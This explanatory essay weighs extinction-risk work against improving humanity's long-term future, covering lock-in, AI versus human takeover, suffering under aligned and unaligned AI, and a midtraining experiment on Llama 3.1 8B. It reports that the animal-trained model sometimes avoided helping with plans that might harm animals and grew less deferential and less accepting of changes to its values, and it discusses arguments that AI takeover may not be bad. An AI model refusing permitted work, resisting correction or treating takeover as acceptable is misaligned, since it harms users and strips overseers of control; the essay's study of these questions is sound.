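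The case for survival work depends on a similar assumption, and is strongest if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are very safe. If the risk of collapse stayed at Dickens's 20 percent in every century, a civilisation that survived this one would last about four more on average, so saving it would not have an astronomical benefit. If the risk instead fell to 0.1 percent a century after this one, it would last about a thousand more centuries. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, noted that people who expect risk to fall this way often have space settlement in mind, since no single disaster could reach a civilisation spread over many stars. But distance would also protect the settlers' ideas and institutions from whatever replaced them on Earth, so if space settlement makes survival permanent, it may make the settlers' values permanent too.

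AI could have this effect sooner. Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, and Hutchinson accepts that advanced AI might make rulers immortal, perhaps by running their minds on computers. She also notes that new technology has often overturned balances of power, and AI will bring a lot of it at once. Tomasik relied on lock-in from the start. He thought drift or evolution would very likely erase his values, but saw some chance that within a few centuries a single power would control the world and preserve its goals indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* also answers the wash-out argument by pointing to lock-in.

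At the symposium, Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, either because AI will enforce institutions or because whoever holds a star system will be able to defend it against any attacker. He also expected some earlier decisions, possibly including rules on digital rights or space governance, to matter by influencing a later lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, one user worried that the first missions to other galaxies would carry bad values with them. Hutchinson tentatively expected later, faster probes to overtake those missions, giving people a chance to correct the mistake.

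She ends up unsure. She suspects that longtermists round a small chance of locking in good values down to zero and overstate how permanent the benefits of preventing extinction are. She now gives somewhat more weight to risks that would leave humans alive. That seems a fair reading of the argument, because wash-out is a strong objection to a campaign whose effects must survive thousands of years of open debate, but a much weaker one if AI or space settlement could end the debate within a few decades.

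### Leaving the choice to later generations

Someone who doubts that the future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide what to do. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, argues in a passage that Anthis quotes that later generations will have much more time to study whether civilisation should expand, stay the same size or shrink. Extinction would take that choice away, so survival has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

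Anthis objects that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so the argument assumes that later generations will choose well, which is close to what it is supposed to show. He also thinks that spreading good values cannot safely wait until after AI, because the chance may be gone by then. Designers might lock in an AI system's values, colony ships might travel too fast for new instructions to catch up, or society might become too scattered for a reform movement to reach everyone.

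Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who defend reducing extinction risk in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also think that option value is small. Later generations could prevent a harmful expansion into space only if they recognized the harm, cared enough to give up the profits, and stopped every group from going. The generations most likely to do all three are those that would have settled space humanely anyway.

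Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, careful descendants would settle space humanely, for a value of +10. In the other, indifferent rulers would settle it cruelly, for a value of −10. Having the option not to expand leaves the average at zero, because the careful descendants have no reason to use it and the rulers should use it but won't. The option adds value only if careful people discover that even their own expansion would do more harm than good. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds 0.07.

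Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a different reason to expect the future to be good. Later generations will probably want some of the things we would value on reflection, or things we are neutral about, and will rarely want the very things we think are bad. Powerful technology would help them get what they want, so they should do more good than harm on purpose. But they could also cause harm that nobody intends, as people did when they built factory farms to get cheap meat and made animals suffer as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such side effects could outweigh the intended good, but think that a little concern for powerless beings could prevent much of the harm.

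Critics who give suffering more weight find this too hopeful. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering, so a future with vast numbers of miserable lives is bad however many happy ones it also contains. Others point out that a very good future may need many things at once, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, whereas severe pain is bad on its own. If value is the product of many factors, as in the model Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, most futures would lack most of the possible good, with no matching reduction in suffering. An argument for improving the future can therefore also be a reason to doubt that its existence is good.

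Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that space may not stay empty if humans die out. Another species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might arrive, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect either to share fewer of our values. Even someone who thinks human settlement of space would do more harm than good might then prefer that humans survive. One critic calculated that if others settle space with probability *p* and do *x* times as much harm as humans would, human survival leads to less expected harm only when *p* × *x* is more than 1. If the chance of other settlers is one in four, they would have to do more than four times as much harm. They would also start millions of years later and so reach less of the universe.

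Survival matters less to optimists if other civilisations would use the resources that humanity left behind. Maxime Riché, a participant in Tremlett's symposium, estimated that they would recover at least 84 percent of the resources humanity would otherwise use, though his estimate relies on a decision theory that not everyone accepts. If they used those resources as well as humans would, extinction would destroy at most 16 percent as much value as it first seemed to. MacAskill said that he had long favoured better futures over preventing total extinction partly for this reason, though he thought it could reduce the value of survival work by at most a factor of ten.

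Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of this benefit assumes that future people will put 40 times as much into helping others as into harming them. One critic, who would accept a ratio of at most 10 to 1, found that lowering the ratio to that level was enough to make the expected harm larger than the expected relief. Nobody has evidence for either ratio, so this is a weak argument for reducing extinction risk first.

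The remaining arguments are less speculative. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values or develop dangerous technology in a desperate race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such disasters has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. Much of the work on extinction risk also promotes peace and international coordination, which would help later generations make careful decisions. Even many people who expect little good from the future value these benefits. But they are a weaker reason to work on preventing AI takeover, because a takeover is less likely to stop at a partial disaster, and a donor who cared mainly about peace could fund it directly.

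Even if reducing extinction risk does good, other work might do more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they cannot settle this, but they favour devoting a large share of effort to extinction risk because the risks arise this century and people already have reasonable ideas for reducing them, whereas most attempts to improve values could wait and have less predictable effects.

### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

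At the symposium, a forum user suggested that work on extinction has more allies, which makes it easier but also less neglected than work on values. MacAskill agreed and thought neglectedness mattered more, arguing that problems differ less in tractability than in scale or neglectedness. He added that a problem hardly anybody has tried to solve has a reasonable chance of being fairly tractable, and that work on better futures covers many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be hopeless. This is a good argument for paying some people to find out how tractable these problems are, but a weaker one for moving most of the money before they have done so.

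Others questioned whether the US government's figure for the value of a life, which MacAskill also cited at the symposium, shows how much society will pay for survival. Christopher Clay replied that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and Tremlett doubted that a measure used for small budget decisions could be applied to the end of a country. If they are right, survival may be more neglected than MacAskill thinks. David Moss, however, suggested that a concrete project such as promoting democracy might win more support than reducing AI risk, although his early research did not suggest this.

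Greg Colbourn expected misaligned superintelligence soon, in which case he thought everyone would probably be dead before work on the direction of civilisation produced results. John took a longer view but treated it as an open question whether anything could predictably shape the far future, and said that much of the field's recent work had been listing things that might.

Another user, Lizka, asked what anyone would do differently after choosing between the two goals. The user who had raised the question of allies found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A slower, more careful transition to superintelligent AI, with more work on alignment and control, would make extinction less likely and would probably also improve the future if humanity survived.

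## Whether a future shaped by AI would be good

MacAskill thinks AI safety is mostly about who guides the long-term future, because civilisation will almost certainly have a long-term future whoever is in charge. In a May 2026 comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1 percent, because AI or another species could still settle space without humans. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50 percent.

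These figures do not show that 50 times as much is at stake in the value of the future as in survival. The extinction of Earth-originating life would destroy everything that life might have achieved, whereas a "meaningful" change in the future's value could be fairly small. If such changes were typically 2 percent, a 50 percent chance of one would matter about as much as a 1 percent chance of losing everything. MacAskill's argument works only if the changes are larger than that and people can foresee their direction. He accepts that not knowing the direction lowers his figure, but not by enough to change his mind.

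Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at 40 percent. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) An AI that killed everyone could still spread to the stars, so this figure is compatible with MacAskill's 1 percent. But the two seem to disagree about what a takeover would mean for people. MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humans survive beyond 2100 is more than 50 percent, and perhaps 80 percent or more. All of current civilisation could run on about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive for keeping people alive might be enough. The AI might feel nostalgia, keep a promise it made to win human help, or want people for experiments. Other commenters thought extinction more likely, and survival as experimental subjects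 would hardly be a good outcome.

Whether humanity survives also doesn't determine what an AI would do with the rest of the universe. It could spare humanity and still fill other galaxies with misery, or murder eight billion people and then create a great many happy minds.

### The value of an AI civilisation

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a future under human control to one under AI control. A total utilitarian cares whether the beings in a future live good lives, and AIs could live good lives without wanting what humans want. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips might be conscious and enjoy making them, much as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch.

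Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious and not very alien. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once and may arise naturally in complex minds. AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they should pick up human ideas about what is valuable even if their developers fail to align them.

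He also thinks human control is less attractive to a utilitarian than it sounds. Few people are utilitarians, and when they create sentient beings other than their own children, they usually want something from them, such as meat. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Whether the AI workers who supply them are conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious workers are cheaper to run, as it would if AIs were in charge. He concludes that alignment is clearly good for people alive today but may be roughly neutral by total utilitarian standards.

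Barnett was partly answering Paul Christiano, who had considered the same question in 2018. Christiano thought people were too quick to compare AIs to children who will go on to make strange art of their own, when they could just as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He warned against confusing concern for an AI's welfare with approval of its goals, since someone can want a conscious AI to be treated well but not want it to control the galaxy. He thought some unaligned AIs would make good successors, especially if they came from a process much like human evolution. He reluctantly guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them, but said that more thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90 percent.

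Christiano guessed that alignment would still protect three-quarters of the value at stake. He also preferred aligned AI because it would let people keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. Barnett finds this appeal to option value arbitrary because it assumes that humans are the right ones to choose.

One critic argued that Barnett's essay focused on the wrong source of value, because minds created deliberately to live excellent lives could contain far more value, for the same computing power, than minds that happen to enjoy their work. How good the future is would then depend largely on who tries to create such lives, and the critic expected thoughtful humans to come closer to his own values than AIs would. Barnett replied that an AI that made itself intensely happy for selfish reasons would add just as much value as one that did the same for somebody else.

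Another commenter, Rohin, offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including his own. If aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, Rohin's values get a thousandth of the influence. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the full million, his get a millionth on average, so alignment is a thousand times better for him. But Barnett disputes that the AI's values would be drawn at random. If learning from human writing gave the AI a thousand sets of values with an even chance of including Rohin's, his would get a two-thousandth of the influence on average, and alignment would be only twice as good.

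Barnett asked whether Rohin was equally worried about the next generation of humans, since utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago and could disappear. Rohin said that he would be unhappy if later generations glorified war and slavery, but that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI and expects their values to be closer to his.

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett contrasts AI takeover with an asteroid that wipes out all complex life and leaves the universe empty. An AI takeover would leave a civilisation behind, so he thinks people who treat both as the loss of nearly all future value must be giving special weight to the human species. A commenter objected that Barnett had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. Barnett replied that it could equally well be worth more, and that people should suspend judgement.

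But suspending judgement does not make the two futures equally valuable in expectation. We know that humans are conscious and that some want to help all sentient beings. We could not be sure of either with an AI that had seized power. Barnett is still right that a takeover is not automatically as bad as the asteroid. Claiming that it is requires an argument that the AI's future would be worth almost nothing.

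### Takeover by humans

The alternative to AI control might be control by one person or a small group. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, first published January 2025), Tom Davidson compares the two and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor a system far more closely than society can monitor a person.

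However, the comparison should be between the AI and the human who would actually seize power, and neither would be average. If an AI takes over, its developers must have failed to align it in some way, but Davidson thinks they might have failed to make it obedient while still giving it fairly good goals. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI with strange goals would not be. But a dictator with unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people.

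Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for getting things done. An AI with the resulting drives might waste much of the universe, though he expects it to create a good deal of value too.

Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought he was too optimistic about this. One said the argument works only if alignment is easy, and expected the growing use of automated rewards to make it hard. Another pointed out that AI systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that an AI is more likely than a dictator to kill everyone, since most of what people want involves other people. A brutal regime, unlike extinction, also leaves some chance of a better future.

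This dispute matters for alignment research because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would also be useful for staging a coup. In his May 2026 comments, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and AI safety researchers put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power. In February, he asked participants at a summit on existential security to rank nine causes. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. The sample was tiny, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to answer may not have been typical.

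### Suffering under aligned and unaligned AI

People who mainly want to prevent suffering need to know which future would contain less of it. Tomasik tentatively thinks that aligned AI might produce more suffering than unaligned AI.

A future shaped by aligned AI could contain more suffering than one shaped by misaligned AI. An AI with no interest in minds might create few of them, whereas people with aligned AI would probably create many, for company, work or entertainment. Most people also want to preserve wild nature, where animals suffer hunger and disease, and Dickens worries that humans could spread it to other planets. Some humans are also cruel or want revenge, unlike a paperclip maximiser, and aligned AI would let the most powerful of them act on those desires.

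Unaligned AI could still be worse. It might need vast numbers of worker minds, and if suffering made them more productive, it would have no compassion to stop it from making them suffer. One commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that intelligent workers would need anything as crude as pain, but thought fear and stress might well be useful to them. Dickens thinks misaligned AI would most likely be an improvement for animals over the present, because wiping out wild animals would end their suffering, but that it might instead greatly increase suffering in the universe.

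An unlikely outcome could easily matter more than the likely one. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 99 percent chance of removing one unit of suffering and a 1 percent chance of adding a thousand. On average it adds about nine units, even though it almost always reduces suffering. Someone who cares mostly about suffering therefore cannot choose between aligned and misaligned AI based only on which is more likely to turn out well. They also need estimates of the extreme cases, and nobody has good ones.

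For such a person, it makes sense to look for work that would reduce suffering whoever ends up in control. This could include building concern for all sentient beings into AI systems and preventing cruel people from gaining absolute power. In a comment on Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, James Faville suggested that research on decision theory might also reveal ways to make an unaligned AI treat sentient beings better without fully aligning it.

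### Whether aligned AI would be good for animals

A decade ago, Dickens expected alignment to work through something like coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI pursues what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He felt fairly confident that what humanity would want would include concern for all sentient beings. Developers today instead train models on human ratings of their answers and on written lists of values, and Dickens does not know what a superintelligence that followed such a list would do.

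Dickens's example is the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. As of March 2026, he writes, it included "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the many values that Claude should weigh. He doubts that an AI following it would ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it serves. He is also unsure that it should, because an AI that takes drastic action on its own moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were slightly wrong.

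To estimate whether aligned AI would be good for animals, Dickens divides the future into five cases:

| Case | Probability | Chance that aligned AI is good for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Current alignment methods, or extensions of them, work | 15% | 50% |
| Superintelligence takes a long time to arrive | 15% | 80% |
| Humanity decides not to build it | 15% | 80% |
| Nothing dramatic happens, or his whole picture is wrong | 15% | not included |
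| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 40% | not included |

Delay gives people time to find a deeper solution to alignment, which he thinks is more likely to be good for animals. The 50 percent for current methods simply reflects his ignorance. The three cases with aligned AI have a combined probability of 45 percent, so the chance that aligned AI is good for animals is:

*(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ 45% = 70%*

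This calculation assumes that every delay ends in a solution, though delay only provides the opportunity for one. If half the delays ended in failure, the result would be (15% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ 30%, or 65 percent. The result is not very sensitive to this assumption, but it depends heavily on the 80 and 50 percent figures, for which he has little evidence.

Even at 70 percent, aligned AI would have a 30 percent chance of being bad for animals, and almost nobody is working to prevent that. Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, asks whether a dollar would do more good there than in general alignment research. In his model, a dollar buys more progress on a problem that is cheaper to solve. Progress on animals counts only if somebody also solves alignment and the resulting AI would not have been good for animals anyway. He uses these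 inputs, giving 90 percent ranges for the last three:

| Input | Dickens's figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that somebody solves alignment | 12% |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is to solve | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier for animal work | 1 to 10 |
| How bad a bad outcome is, if a good one is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

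He gets the 12 percent by comparing likely spending on alignment with its cost, which he puts between $1 billion and $1 trillion. The field-building multiplier reflects the hope that early work on animals will attract more people and money. He gives general alignment no such multiplier because it is already well known.

In the model, a dollar spent on animals buys 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, with a 90 percent range of 0.22 to 5.1. If the ranges for cheapness and field-building average about 12 and 4, the ratio is roughly 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3, or 1.7, where 0.3 is the chance that aligned AI is not good for animals by default.

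This figure compares progress on each problem, regardless of the value of solving it. If only the benefit to animals counts, the advantage of animal work rises to 2.7 (range 0.34 to 7.9), because general alignment work helps animals only if aligned AI turns out to be good for them. The case for animal work depends on the field-building multiplier, which Dickens chose by intuition. If the multiplier is fixed at 1, the 2.7 falls to about 0.67, which makes alignment work 1.5 times as cost-effective for animals.

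Dickens's figure for how bad a bad outcome would be matters even more. He assumes that a good future would be designed for flourishing and that a bad one would merely neglect animals. But he says one could reasonably make the bad future 100 times as bad as the good one is good, if it spread wild animal suffering across the universe. Above about 2.3 times, the 30 percent chance of a bad outcome would outweigh the 70 percent chance of a good one. General alignment work would then harm animals on average, because in the model, misaligned AI is neither good nor bad for them. Dickens admits he does not know how to account for the effects of misaligned AI.

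Dickens ranks both animal work and alignment research below advocacy for a pause in building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. He already preferred a pause to more alignment research, and since the model shows no dramatic advantage for animal work over alignment, he concludes that a pause is better than animal work too. This does not quite follow, because if animal work is 2.7 times as good as alignment research, pause advocacy must be more than 2.7 times as good as alignment research to be better than animal work, and the model does not estimate the value of pause advocacy.

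Barnett opposes a long pause because people alive today might die before AI could cure their diseases or slow their ageing. If only their interests count, he thinks delay probably does more harm than good when the risk of extinction is below about one in three. A longtermist would give this harm much less weight, but to support a pause would have to believe that it improves the far future.

Dickens also argues that most alignment research is about getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal, so the same techniques could make it care about animals. Persuading people to choose that goal would be harder, and that is a problem of value spreading. The possible approaches he lists include animal advocacy aimed at AI developers and research on making language models friendlier to animals.

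### Training a model to care about animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested one way of doing this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on 2,700 AI-written documents, such as research proposals and policy memos, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good work. They trained another copy on similar documents about urban density. They then trained both copies on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals.

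The test had 26 questions. One asked for strategies for moving a colony of foxes out of a city park, and a good answer would cover how each strategy might harm the foxes. Another AI model graded the answers. The copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7 percent, against 44.8 percent for the control. It also scored higher on a separate test of compassion towards humans, although its documents never mentioned them. It did worse than the control at giving practical recommendations, perhaps because it tended to avoid helping with plans that might harm animals.

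So a modest number of documents can change how a small model writes about animals, and the change can survive some unrelated training. But 5,000 examples is far less training than a commercial model would go through afterwards. In another comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the model on animal documents and another on questions and answers about animals. The documents worked much better at first, with a score of 76.8 percent against 40.4 percent. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

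Nobody has checked whether human experts would agree with the AI grader. The experiment also measured only answers to questions, and a model that writes kindly about foxes might act differently if it were running a farm or designing digital workers. No one has tested whether such training would shape the goals of a much stronger system, let alone keep them stable for centuries.

On some questions, the model trained on animal documents gave answers that were less deferential to people and less accepting of changes to its values, though a standard test of willingness to accept correction found no difference. If the effect is real, training an AI to hold on to good values could make it harder to correct when its values are wrong.
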